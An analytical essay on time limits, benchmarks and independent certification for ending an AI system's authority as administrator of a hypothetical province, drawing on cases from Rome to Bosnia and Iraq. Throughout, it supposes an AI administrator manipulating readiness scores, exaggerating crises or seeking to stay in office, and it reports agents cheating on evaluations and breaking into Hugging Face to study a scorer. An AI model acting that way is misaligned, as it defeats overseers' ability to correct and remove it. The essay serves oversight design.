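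Stambaugh also draws on research by Connie Gersick, who studied groups that worked together for anything from an hour to several months. Almost exactly halfway through the time available, each group stopped muddling and began to focus on finishing. He admits that findings about cooperative groups may not carry over to former enemies. They may be a better fit for a provincial office preparing for a handover. On a 24-month term, the delegating body could set an interim deadline at month 12 and allow a renewal vote only between months 18 and 21, which would leave at least three months to prepare for the outcome.

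Deadlines also have critics. In 2001 the UN Secretary-General warned in *No exit without strategy* that the UN had too often left a country only to see violence return. Chesterman (2001), in *Kosovo in Limbo*, replied that leading Security Council members too often wanted "no strategy without an exit". Setting a date alone cannot make a successor competent or settle which successor should take over.

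### Fixed terms in Rome, Eastern Slavonia and the Saar

As far as the surviving record shows, Roman dictators kept to their six-month limit for roughly three centuries. The consuls, Rome's ordinary chief magistrates, stayed in office under a dictator, so they could govern when he stepped down. The dictatorship then fell out of use for 120 years, until Sulla took Rome with an army and became dictator in 82 BC with no fixed term. He eventually resigned voluntarily. Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, then received it for ten years in 46 and for life in 44, weeks before his assassination.

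Neither man had to defy the six-month rule openly, because Roman institutions granted each of them a different term when refusing would have been dangerous. A time limit is reliable only if the office-holder has no power over the people who can change it. Even without an army, an AI administrator has some power over council members if it pays their salaries and rules on their land claims. The statute could assign those few decisions to a human official from the first day.

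The UN's administration of Eastern Slavonia was capped at twelve months, plus twelve more on request, and the cap held. The Security Council created the mission on 15 January 1996, and it closed exactly two years later. The narrow mandate and the agreement on the region's future helped, and the force commander, Johan Schoups, whom Chesterman cites, also credited having enough military force to back them. Few refugees had returned in the year after demilitarisation, and 180 civilian police monitors stayed on when the mission closed, but the cap prevented this unfinished work from becoming a reason to keep governing.

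International rule of the Saar, a coal-mining region on the French border, also ended on time. The Treaty of Versailles put the region under a League of Nations commission for fifteen years, after which the inhabitants would choose between France, Germany and continued League rule. They voted in January 1935, and about 90 per cent chose Germany, which Hitler had ruled for two years. The League handed the territory over on 1 March. It had obtained a German promise that delayed the racial laws there for a year, which gave some of the Saar's Jews time to leave.

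This was a model of a credible exit, because the administrator left when it was supposed to and respected a vote. But an expiry date can take power away from the administrator without making the next government decent. If the administrator were allowed to stay when the successor turned out badly, the system, or its contractor, would have a reason to find fault with every successor. It would be safer to let the delegating body choose a different human successor and still require the system to leave on the date.

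### Emergency powers that their holder renews

Default termination works much like default continuation when the holder of a power can extend it with a routine notice. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares a national emergency gains access to special powers in other laws. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress during the preceding 90 days. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it for more than 45 years.

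The original Act let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but which does not go to the president. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a different law, which allowed one house of Congress to overturn a decision to let an immigrant stay. The Supreme Court held that a measure with legislative effect must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. The emergency procedure did not meet the second requirement, so in 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

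Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In 2019 Congress voted to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short. Congress ended the Covid emergency by joint resolution in 2023, but Joe Biden signed that resolution.

The *Chadha* ruling removed the check but left the delegated power in place. A court could do the same to the province, for example by ruling that foreign donors may not vote to end an authority granted by a local statute. The drafters can guard against this by specifying that the system's authority ends if a court strikes down the procedure for ending it.

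### Gaza's date and Gaza's condition

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025) set both an expiry date and a condition for handing over control for the Board of Peace, the US-led body that is to oversee Gaza's transition. Paragraph 8 authorises the Board until 31 December 2027, subject to further action by the Council. Paragraph 2 describes it as a transitional administration until the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily completed its reform program" and can take back control of Gaza securely and effectively.

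If the reforms are unfinished at the end of 2027, the Board's authorization probably still expires, because the Council "decides" the end date in paragraph 8 but only "welcomes" the Board's role in paragraph 2. To continue, the Board would need a renewal, which any permanent member could veto. The resolution does not specify who would govern Gaza after the expiry if the Palestinian Authority was not ready, or who judges whether the reforms are satisfactory.

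In November 2026 the Board's envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, warned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a letter that the Board would have to hand back its mandate early if Israel did not keep its commitments under the ceasefire plan. The letter set no deadline. Magid (2026) reports it in *Board of Peace warns PM it will return Gaza mandate*, citing an Israeli official and two other unnamed sources. The Palestinian committee meant to run Gaza had not then entered the territory, and the stabilisation force had not deployed, because Israel had withheld its approval. Earlier in the year Hamas had been the obstacle, delaying talks on its weapons until July.

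Israel's cabinet approved the entry of the force's first contingent on 29 November, according to JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026), and Mladenov welcomed the decision at the Security Council the next day. The letter's threat may have helped, but its effect is hard to isolate because Israel had also just held an election and the Board's officials had been criticising Netanyahu in public.

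Most exit conditions are meant to stop an administrator from staying too long. Gaza shows that an administrator can also use the threat of leaving as leverage, particularly where nobody else is ready to govern. The province's contractor could try this in month 14 by threatening to switch off the system unless it is paid more. The delegating body should be free to end the arrangement early, but the contractor should have to give six months' notice and hand over the records and keys before it leaves.

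### Keys that stop working

A statute can end an AI system's legal authority on a set date, but the system can still move money if its payment key keeps working. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols for AI agents can show that an agent has technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it. They also argue that, given published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, a responsible official could not authorise such an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority.

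Expiring credentials can end the system's technical access when its legal authority ends. In the province, a small server controlled by the delegating body could issue the system a new key each week. The bank would check the key before every payment, customs before every release, and the registry before every new entry. Each would use its own clock, because a system that controlled the clock could delay the deadline. The server would not issue any key valid past the statute's end date. Any key the system passed to another program would stop working when the weekly key did.

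When the term ends, nobody would have to rush to find and cancel the system's passwords. A stolen or copied key would work for at most seven days. The successor should still replace the old credentials, as the end-state test requires.

Automatic expiry can also end something that everyone wanted to continue. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain. The server should therefore issue the weekly keys automatically during the term and warn two named officials if it fails to issue one. Only changing the final date should require a vote.

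### Keeping the system out of the renewal debate

American presidents renew their own emergency powers, and an AI administrator could come close to doing the same if it wrote the report on which the council votes. Rost observes that delegation normally works because the body that delegates can monitor its agent. A far more capable AI system could reverse this, since it might understand the council much better than the council understood it. Even a modest system that runs the payroll and the land registry holds a good deal of information about each council member.

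The statute should therefore bar the system from requesting a renewal or arguing for one. This is difficult because a fact can work as an argument. The system might report that 4,100 land claims will be undecided if its authority ends on Friday. That may be true, and the council may need to know it. But the system could choose when to mention it and leave out that 3,900 of those claims were undecided a year ago.

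A fixed reporting form would deal with part of the problem. Before the system starts work, the delegating body can list the figures it wants each quarter, such as backlogs, error rates and costs, and require the same figures in the same order until the system's term ends. Human staff would write the renewal paper from these figures and their own checks. If the system detects a real danger in the handover, it should report it to the successor, who could change the handover plan but not the expiry date.

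Banning the contractor's employees from speaking about renewal would be hard to defend, because they are citizens with opinions. The contract can still bar the company from paying for a renewal campaign, require it to publish its meetings with council members, and forbid it to use the system to contact the public about the vote. Without that last rule, the company could add a note to every teacher's payslip pointing out that the system had paid them on time.

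### A cap on the total

Renewals also need a limit, or the province could end up like southern Lebanon, where a short mandate is always extended. The province could easily adapt Eastern Slavonia's formula by setting a 24-month term and limiting extensions to twelve months in total.

The cap should apply to the job, not the product. Otherwise the contractor could restart the 36 months by installing a new version under a new name. If a council brought the system back after a botched payroll, that would be a new grant, but the time would count towards the same 36 months.

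No cap can bind a legislature that is free to repeal it, as the Romans found. The province can make repeal slower and more visible by requiring the consent of both the council and the donors, two votes at least 30 days apart, and a published reason. If the council and the donors still want the system after that, they can keep it, and perhaps they should be able to.

### The day after

An expiry date is credible only if legislators could accept letting the authority lapse. If a lapse would stop customs revenue and salaries, even legislators who dislike the system will vote to keep it. The statute therefore needs a fallback that works without the system and is tolerable for a few months, though worse than a proper handover.

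Customs officers could use the existing valuation table for 60 days and then, if the customs office had adopted no replacement, charge a flat rate calculated from the cargo list. The finance office could have the bank repeat the last approved payroll for up to three months, with officials removing people who had died or left. Some payments would be wrong, but the office could correct them later. The registry would record uncontested sales by hand and leave disputed claims until the human tribunal could hear them. These arrangements need some trained staff, but far fewer than the full service.

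The Lebanon force's closure shows how to separate the end of authority from the work of leaving. Its operations are due to stop on 31 December 2026, and it then has up to a year to withdraw. Libnanews' *UNIFIL* reports that during that year the force may protect its own people and premises, and help protect civilians within its means, but its general patrols and ceasefire monitoring end. One planning scenario kept 1,037 soldiers and 464 civilians for the final stage. An AI contractor could have a similar period to export records and answer questions, during which the system could read old files but not issue decisions.

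### The last months of a term

A known end date can change how a contractor behaves before that date. Suppose that cutting a corner would bring the contractor a gain *g*, but with probability *p* it would be caught and lose future business worth *V*. It has reason to behave as long as *pV* is larger than *g*. In a final term with no possible renewal, *V* falls towards zero, and the same small gain may become worth taking. A total cap therefore removes one reason for good conduct at the end, though without a cap the contractor has a lasting reason to make itself hard to replace. Holding back a fifth of the fee until the 90-day check after handover would give the contractor something to lose in its final term.

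It is less clear that this calculation applies to the AI system. If it behaves well because of its training, the expiry date should make no difference to its behavior. If it values staying in office, or has a goal that it can pursue only in office, it has least to lose in the final months. Even a system with no such motive may rush if its instructions reward clearing the backlog before the deadline. Iraq's occupation authority issued more than a third of its orders in its last months, and an AI system could act much faster, issuing a thousand land rulings in an afternoon.

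The system's powers should therefore shrink before they end. In the last 90 days, it could lose the power to make new general rules or commitments that run past the expiry date, and its land rulings could require a human signature. The delegating body could also hand over services one at a time, starting with whichever was ready, so that less depended on the moment of expiry.

A crisis in the final weeks is harder to plan for. Say a flood closes the main road in month 23, customs revenue halves, and ending the system's authority on schedule begins to look reckless. The timing alone would not be evidence that the system was trying to stay, because if serious crises strike the province at random about once a year, there is a 22 per cent chance of at least one in the last three months. But a system that wanted to stay could exaggerate a crisis, or let one develop by holding too many trucks,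 and the council might learn of the crisis only from the system's own figures.

Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency mechanisms tend to become normal and expand. The statute should therefore set the terms of a crisis extension before a crisis begins. It could allow one 30-day extension, for the affected service only, counted towards the total cap. The delegating body would have to vote for it on evidence from people who had inspected the damage without using the system's data. The flood might justify another month of automated customs, but the teachers' payroll and the land registry would still change hands on the original date.

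## Choosing benchmarks the administrator cannot turn to its advantage

An expiry date ends the system's authority whether or not anyone is ready to take over. Many designers would rather tie the exit to benchmarks, which are measurable conditions that must be met before the handover. For example, the province's statute could keep the system in the customs house until human officers value 90 per cent of cargoes correctly. The system could influence whether the officers meet that benchmark, because it decides which cargoes they practise on and keeps the records of their results.

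### Bosnia replaces a date with seven requirements

The Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organisations, sponsors Bosnia's High Representative, and its Steering Board oversees the office. The Board first planned to close the office in June 2007, then in June 2008, but dropped both dates. A UN record attributes the second change to deadlock among Bosnia's politicians and to the uncertainty that followed Kosovo's declaration of independence. Agence Europe's *International community no longer sets date but conditions for closure of Office* (2008) reported that the Board unanimously adopted a list of requirements instead in February 2008.

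Lajčák (2008), then High Representative, defended the change the same day in *Press conference by the High Representative Miroslav Lajčák*. He argued that nobody could foresee events well enough to fix a date, and that a deadline encouraged local politicians to wait it out. He thought objectives would motivate them because everyone knew that meeting those objectives would make Bosnia a better-functioning state. A German reporter pointed out that setting conditions had not worked well in Bosnia before. A Swiss colleague asked whether local leaders really wanted the office to leave, and Lajčák conceded that they disagreed.

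The list became known as "5+2", for five objectives that the Bosnian authorities had to deliver and two further conditions. The table gives all seven as the Peace Implementation Council (2008) declared them. The information on their status in 2026 comes mostly from OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), published in May.

| Requirement | Who controls it | State in 2026 |
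|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and sustainable division of state property between levels of government | The State parliament, where parties from either half of the country can block a law | No progress; Serb parties and the main Croat party rejected a bill |
| Acceptable and sustainable settlement of defence property | The same parliament | Unsettled; OHR treats it together with state property |
| Completion of the Brčko Final Award | The District and the two halves of the country; the supervisor, an OHR official, watches compliance | Generally positive, apart from a dispute over a building that Republika Srpska bought there |
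| Fiscal sustainability, through a permanent formula for sharing indirect taxes and a National Fiscal Council | The State government and the governments of the two halves | Fragile; attempts to convene the Fiscal Council failed |
| Entrenchment of the rule of law, shown by a war crimes strategy, a law on aliens and asylum, and a justice reform strategy | The State government and parliament | Stalled, mostly on matters that the 2008 list did not name |
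| Signing of a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the EU | Bosnia and the EU | Signed in June 2008 |
| A positive assessment of the situation by the Steering Board, based on full compliance with the Dayton agreement | The Steering Board | Not given |

The last requirement is the sponsors' own overall judgement. Bosnia could deliver everything else and still fail.

The office was still open in December 2026, nearly nineteen years after the Steering Board wrote the list. It had reported no progress on the list that October, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*. The Board met in Sarajevo for two days, ending on 2 December, according to Sarajevo Times' *Crishock after the PIC Session* (2026). Afterwards the acting High Representative, Louis Crishock, urged Bosnia's newly elected leaders to make progress on 5+2 and to settle state property, N1's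 *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms* reported.

### Who kept the office open?

Critics of the office can argue that it and its sponsors could always keep its closure requirements from being met. The requirements use words like "acceptable", "sustainable" and "entrenchment" without defining a threshold. Under the declaration, threatening rhetoric also counts against full compliance with Dayton, so a few inflammatory speeches could be enough to withhold the positive assessment. A later communiqué from the Peace Implementation Council keeps the office in place until the Board determines that Bosnia has met all seven requirements, and the office itself monitors progress.

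The list also covers more than it did. By the end of 2008 Bosnia had passed the law on aliens and asylum and adopted both strategies, the three things the Board had named as evidence of the rule of law. Under the same heading in 2026, OHR discussed new laws on the courts and the judicial council, vacancies on the Constitutional Court, corruption and money laundering. SRNA's *Srpska committed to Dayton, constitutional order being undermined by the OHR* reports that Republika Srpska's government goes much further and accuses the office of governing illegally through imposed decisions.

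The office's defenders blame local leaders, and OHR itself attributes the failure to chronic disagreement among the main parties. There is good evidence for this. According to a UN record, the Bosnian authorities made progress on the list in April and June 2008, but from July they hardened their positions on state property and Brčko. More recently, Republika Srpska has refused to accept the Constitutional Court's rulings on state property. It has also blocked the quarterly adjustment of tax shares, which by October 2026 had cost the Federation, the other half of the country, more than 150 million Bosnian marks, according to Mondo's *Izvještaj OHR-a pred Savjetom bezbjednosti UN*. Those figures come from the office, which is a party to the dispute, but anyone can check that parliament has passed no law on state property. The High Representative could have imposed one, but that would have done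 little to show that Bosnia could govern itself.

The leaders who most obstruct the list also most want the office gone. Republika Srpska's assembly has demanded its closure. But several of the objectives would strengthen the central state, which those leaders want to weaken, so they press for closure without conditions. The politicians who would gladly meet the objectives are in less of a hurry to see the office close. Denis Bećirović, the Bosniak member of the country's presidency, defended the office's powers at the Security Council in October 2026, as the Serbian newspaper Novosti's *KRAJ OHR "SVIRA" I AMERIKA* reported. These conflicting aims may explain more of the delay than bad faith does. Lajčák's argument wrongly assumed that all the main leaders wanted a stronger state.

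The list also let the sponsors put off an argument over whether to close the office. Russia had been advocating closure, according to Security Council Report's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2008), but agreed to keep the office until Bosnia met the benchmarks, provided this happened as quickly as possible. By October 2026 the benchmarks were still unmet and the sponsors were arguing again. Britain's representative told the Security Council that the office had to continue because 5+2 was unmet, according to RTV Slon's *Velika Britanija u UN-u*. Russia wanted it closed without further conditions. The United States did not go that far, but its representative described a successful High Representative as one who might work himself out of a job.

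### The arithmetic of seven conditions

Suppose Bosnia has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of seven requirements by a given review, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. It would need about a 91 per cent chance on each requirement to have an even chance of meeting all seven.

All-or-nothing lists also help anyone who wants a delay. A blocker can cut the chance of passing from 21 per cent to zero by withholding only one requirement, and can choose whichever one he loses least by withholding. If any five of the seven were enough, Bosnia would pass with a probability of about 85 per cent, and withholding one requirement would reduce this only to 66 per cent.

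Real requirements are not independent. In Bosnia, the same parliament controls several of them, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where they always do, the chance of meeting them all rises to 80 per cent. That does not help against someone who is determined to block one of the requirements. A country can also meet a requirement and later fail it. OHR counts only five on-time State budgets in the last 25 years, and a government that settled state property in one year could easily miss its budget deadline in the same year.

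A five-of-seven rule would be too crude for the province because some requirements have no substitute. Excellent customs officers, for example, do not make up for a land registry whose files only the contractor can open. Separate lists for each service, like those in the end-state test, would suit the province better.

### Kosovo's standards before status

In April 2002 Michael Steiner, who then ran the UN mission in Kosovo, told the Security Council that Kosovo would have to meet a set of standards before anyone decided whether it could become independent. This policy became known as "standards before status". The eight standards covered functioning democratic institutions, the rule of law, freedom of movement, refugee returns and minority rights, the economy, property rights, dialogue with Belgrade, and the conduct of the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force that included many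 former guerrillas.

Kosovo's elected leaders had only partial control over most of these benchmarks. The UN mission still ran the police and the courts, so it was partly responsible for any poor result on the rule of law. Dialogue with Belgrade required cooperation from a government that opposed independence and had little reason to help Kosovo qualify for it. Serb refugees had to decide for themselves whether to return.

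In March 2004 crowds of Kosovo Albanians attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. Nineteen people died and about 4,000 fled their homes. The riots showed how far Kosovo was from meeting the standards on minorities and freedom of movement, and convinced several governments that leaving its status unresolved any longer was dangerous. The UN Secretary-General asked Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, to review the situation. In *A Comprehensive Review of the Situation in Kosovo* (2005), Eide found that progress on the standards was uneven. New institutions and laws were in place, but the justice system was weak and prospects for minorities were poor. He recommended starting the status talks anyway because he doubted that waiting would produce much more progress. The Security Council agreed in October 2005.

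It is hard to say whether this was a mistake. People who had supported the standards could reasonably complain that rioters had achieved in three days what patient reform had not. But insisting on the standards would have meant governing two million people indefinitely because they had not completed a list that they could not complete alone. Sponsors will drop a benchmark when insisting on it becomes too difficult, so anyone who can make it more difficult, including by violence, has some control over the date.

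Dropping the condition did not end the UN mission either. The status talks ended without agreement, and a single veto in the Security Council could still keep the mission in place.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once a central bank relied on them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which could occur in the province.

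Regressional Goodhart occurs because a test score reflects luck as well as ability, so selecting the highest scores also selects for good luck. Suppose luck accounts for half the variance in monthly scores between customs posts, and ability and luck are both normally distributed. A post that scores 20 points above average then has an expected ability only 10 points above average. A delegating body that hands over the top-scoring post first should expect its score to fall the following month, even if nobody has cheated.

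Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a measure and its goal holds for ordinary values but fails at extreme ones. Fewer appeals against land rulings probably means better rulings, up to a point, but an office that receives no appeals may have made it impossible to appeal.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does nothing for the goal. For example, competent customs posts might have more officers with training certificates, but a council could print more certificates without making any post more competent. Bosnia's rule-of-law objective seems to have failed in much the same way. The Board treated two strategies and a law as evidence of something deeper. Bosnia produced all three within the year, yet in 2026 authorities were still ignoring the Constitutional Court. The office therefore had an honest reason to look beyond the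 documents, but an office that simply wanted to stay open would have done the same.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different aim learns what the measure rewards and acts accordingly. For example, a contractor that wants its contract renewed could send human officers the most confusing cargoes in the week of their test.

Larger samples reduce the effect of luck, and testing the work itself is better than counting certificates. Adversarial Goodhart is harder to counter because the other side can adapt to each correction.

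### From a decision to a score to a reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to find these opportunities before anyone uses them. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect a decision, the things it affects and the decision-maker's goal. A diagram for the customs house could have just three boxes: the system's choice of which cargoes to pass to human officers, the officers' accuracy score, and the extension of the system's term. One arrow would run from the choice to the score, and another from the score to the extension.

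A decision-maker has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive over something if influencing it is a means to the decision-maker's goal. In a diagram with a single decision, this incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the goal. The customs diagram has such a path through the accuracy score, but the incentive may still be absent. For example, if officers get every cargo right regardless of difficulty, the choice of cargoes does not affect the score.

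Whether the path exists also depends on whose goal is in the right-hand box. The contractor earns fees for as long as the term lasts, so its path is plainly there. The AI system has one only if training has left it pursuing continued office, or another goal that requires staying in office. Less sinister goals can also complete a path. If the developers reward the system for improving the officers' scores, it can earn the reward by sending them only identical sacks of cement.

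Designers can remove the incentive to manipulate a benchmark by stopping the system from affecting the score, or by making sure that nothing the system or its contractor wants depends on the score. Most proposals for better benchmarks take the first approach.

### Why the administrator affects every measure

It is very difficult to find a measure of readiness that the administrator of a territory cannot affect. Suppose human officers correctly value 95 per cent of simple cargoes and 70 per cent of complicated ones, and the statute requires 90 per cent overall. If one in ten of their cargoes is complicated, they score 92.5 per cent and pass. If half are, they score 82.5 per cent and fail. The system can therefore change the result by changing the mix of cargoes, even though the officers are equally good in both cases and every record is true.

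An administrator can also hold back its successor by doing its job well. If the system runs payroll perfectly, clerks get no experience of fixing it. Something similar may have happened with Bosnia's finances. In June 2022 the High Representative decreed that State institutions would receive temporary funding whenever politicians failed to pass a budget. The decree kept the state working, and OHR presents it as a stopgap. But it probably also eased the consequences for the politicians responsible, and the office uses timely budgets as one measure of fiscal sustainability.

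An administrator that wants to stay can make its successor look weak. It can also make the successor look strong if it wants to leave with a success on its record, in which case the customs house goes to people who cannot run it.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that capable AI systems do exploit the way people score them. In June, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating, and METR did not consider these figures robust. A delegating body that had written a time horizon into its statute would have had to decide how to score cheating before it could use the benchmark.

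In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their motives are uncertain and they had no position of authority to protect, but they went to great lengths to learn how they would be scored. An AI administrator would have months to study its benchmarks and would already hold most of the relevant files.

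### Four remedies

The obvious first step is to have outsiders collect the data. A neighbouring country's customs service records what each truck carries as it leaves, and the AI system cannot edit those records. Interviewers can ask families whether the land register describes their plots correctly. Outside data collection prevents the system from misreporting how ready its successor is, but the system can still make the successor less ready. For example, a surveyor could accurately report that the successor's officers are out of practice because the system never let them practise.

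Drawing cargoes by lot solves more of the problem. Each morning somebody outside the system could draw one cargo in ten, and human officers would handle those from start to finish. The system could no longer choose an easy or difficult mix, and the officers would get regular practice. It could still affect their work, for instance by answering slowly when they asked for a past valuation, so they should have their own copy of the records.

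Random audits can catch altered or badly handled files, but only if they are large enough. If 2 per cent of land files contain a serious fault, a random sample of 50 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance. The auditors should draw the sample after the files close, from a numbered list that the system does not maintain, because a system that kept the list could leave the worst files off it. Audits also find only the faults that auditors can recognise, so a ruling with sound paperwork but a subtle bias towards one side may pass.

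Fixing the measures in advance would have prevented the quarrel over Bosnia's rule-of-law objective. Before the first day, the delegating body could write down that an officer's valuation counts as correct if it falls within 5 per cent of an independent appraiser's. Neither the contractor nor a nervous council could then add requirements later. Everitt and colleagues apply a similar idea to a system that recommends posts. If designers reward the system for clicks, it can increase its reward by changing readers' opinions so that they click more. If designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted from readers' initial opinions, changing those opinions does not increase its reward.

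But fixed measures are the easiest to study, and they go out of date. A war or a new trade route could leave the province testing its officers on goods that nobody imports any more. A reasonable compromise is to fix the skills and pass marks in the statute and keep the test cases secret until the day of the test. The delegating body could replace an outdated measure, but it should not be able to add one.

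Together, these remedies would make a readiness score much harder to manipulate. It would still not be safe to base the system's exit on that score, because the system would be governing the territory where everyone develops their abilities.

### Letting benchmarks decide how, never whether

The statute can end the system's authority on its expiry date regardless of the scores, and use the scores only to plan the handover. A low score would change who helps, how simple the interim rules are and perhaps which human institution takes over, but would not by itself keep the system or the contractor in place any longer. In the customs diagram, this removes the arrow from the officers' score to the extension of the term.

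For customs, the plan might look like this, with illustrative pass marks and a test in month 18:

| Officers' accuracy on cargoes drawn by lot | How customs changes hands at the end of month 24 |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent or more | Officers take over fully and set their own values |
| 70 to 90 per cent | Officers take over, but charge a flat rate on the kinds of goods they misjudged; visiting officers from another country's customs service advise them |
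| Below 70 per cent | The council charges a flat rate on everything; visiting officers run the post under its orders while local staff train |

Eide's recommendation moved Kosovo's standards some way in this direction. They were no longer a condition for starting the status talks, though the UN kept pressing Kosovo to meet them during the talks. Bosnia may also return to an end date. In October 2026 Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, proposed a last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026).

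The main objection to a fixed date is that local leaders will stop preparing if they are going to receive the authority anyway. Some probably will. But conditions did not produce much preparation in Bosnia, where leaders lost little by blocking the handover. If the date is fixed, a council that neglects its customs officers will soon have to explain its empty budget to voters. Donors can reward preparation with money, for example by paying for a new customs building once officers reach 90 per cent.

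Visiting advisers would not be enough if the successor were dangerous, as in the Saar, rather than unprepared. If the province's finance office planned to drop one ethnic group from the payroll, the delegating body could choose a different human successor, such as a board that the donors and the council appoint together.

Contractors can also profit from a low score without any extension. If the province responds to a weak result by hiring the old system as an adviser, the contractor has a reason to want weak results, so emergency help after a failed test should come from somebody else. Benchmarks are also useful for allowing an early handover when the officers are ready, but the contractor would lose months of fees by succeeding. The contract should therefore pay the full amount even if the handover comes early.

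The statute cannot completely prevent a poor test score from prolonging the system's authority. The council may vote to renew that authority between months 18 and 21, and its members will know how the customs officers did in month 18. A poor score could easily persuade them to vote for more time. The delegating body could instead hold the test in month 22, after the vote, but then the council would decide without knowing whether its officers were competent, and would have only two months to arrange help if they were not. It seems better to let the council see the scores and rely on the twelve-month cap on extensions, which at least limits how much anyone can gain from a bad score.

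## Appointing an independent body to certify readiness

The plan for the customs post depends on the officers' accuracy score, which must come from a certifier, the body that judges whether a successor has met its benchmarks. In the province, the certifier would test the officers in month 18, approve any early handover, and carry out the checks 90 days after the system's exit. Its findings would affect how each service is handed over, but the system's authority would still end on the expiry date.

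A certifier needs four kinds of independence from the administrator: in appointment, money, information and judgement. The first requires that the administrator have no say in who serves on the body or who can dismiss them, and the second that it neither pay for the body's work nor offer its members their next job. The certifier also needs information that doesn't come through the administrator, and enough judgement to draw its own conclusions from that information. A body can meet some of these requirements and still fail. The League of Nations had such a body in 1931, when it had to decide whether Iraq was ready to govern itself.

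### Iraq, 1929 to 1933

After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former Ottoman and German territories under mandates, and each governing power had to report to the League every year. Britain held the mandate for Iraq. The reports went to the Permanent Mandates Commission, a small group of experts appointed by the League's Council. Most members had to come from countries that held no mandate, and none could hold a post that made them directly dependent on their own government, so the commission was fairly independent by the standards of international bodies.

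Britain had first promised to support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932 if the country was making satisfactory progress. The condition offended Iraqi nationalists, and Britain dropped it in November 1929. In June 1930 the two countries signed a treaty of alliance that would take effect when Iraq joined. Britain, the administrator, had chosen the date before the League, the certifier, had decided what made a territory ready for independence. The Council had asked the Commission to suggest general conditions only in January 1930.

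In *The Guardians* (2015), the historian Susan Pedersen argues that Britain expected to protect its interests more cheaply through a treaty with an independent Iraq than through a mandate under League supervision. Britain therefore had a motive to find Iraq ready. Several members of the Commission that judged Iraq's readiness came from colonial powers, which had their own reasons to dislike the precedent, so some of them may have had a motive to find Iraq unready.

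In June 1931, the Commission questioned Sir Francis Humphrys, Britain's High Commissioner in Iraq. Pierre Orts, the Commission's Belgian member, said they could confirm that Iraq had the machinery of a modern state, but could not tell whether it had the public spirit to make that machinery work. He said they had to rely entirely on Britain for that judgment, and asked whether Britain took responsibility for it (League of Nations, 1931).

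Humphrys said that it did. He said that if Iraq proved unworthy of confidence, the British government would bear the "moral responsibility" and would not try to pass it to the Commission. Orts said he was completely satisfied. The chairman thought there was little left to ask, since the mandatory power was the Commission's "only medium for obtaining information".

William Rappard, the Swiss member, was less comfortable. Humphrys had said that in thirty years in Muslim countries he had never found such tolerance as in Iraq, and cited as evidence that Assyrians, a Christian minority, kept arriving from Turkey, Russia and Persia. Rappard suggested that British protection might have attracted them, or that they had merely chosen the least bad country available. He also asked why Iraq needed more British judges if it could stand alone. Humphrys thought this question was unfair. Yet Rappard, too,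 said the British assurance had greatly impressed him.

The Commission's one other source was petitions from inhabitants of Iraq, to which Britain added its own observations. After reading eight from Kurdish groups and individuals, the Commission warned the Council of an uneasiness "undoubtedly prevalent" among Kurds about what would happen when British protection ended. It also asked Britain not to relax its supervision over the treatment of minorities. Some people had suggested that a League representative live in Iraq to watch over the minorities, but Humphrys objected that Iraqis would take this as an insult and that the representative would depend on local interpreters and hear unreliable information. The worry about unreliable information was reasonable, but the Commission's existing information came from a government that wanted a particular verdict.

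In September 1931 the Council accepted the Commission's five conditions for ending a mandate and called for "a searching investigation" of each case. In its report on Iraq, the Commission admitted that its members had had no chance to observe the country firsthand (League of Nations, 1931).

| Condition | How the Commission dealt with it |
|---|---|
| A settled government that can keep essential services running | Accepted Britain's statement because it had no information to justify a contrary opinion |
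| Ability to maintain territorial integrity and political independence | Found that Iraq's army could not repel a foreign aggressor, but counted League membership and the British alliance as protection |
| Ability to keep the peace throughout the territory | Accepted Britain's judgement, again having no information to the contrary |
| Enough money for normal government | Found present finances sound, but gave no opinion on a financial system whose currency was not yet in circulation |
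| Laws and courts that give equal justice to all | Satisfied, subject to some improvements and to guarantees at least as strong as an existing agreement that provided for British judges |

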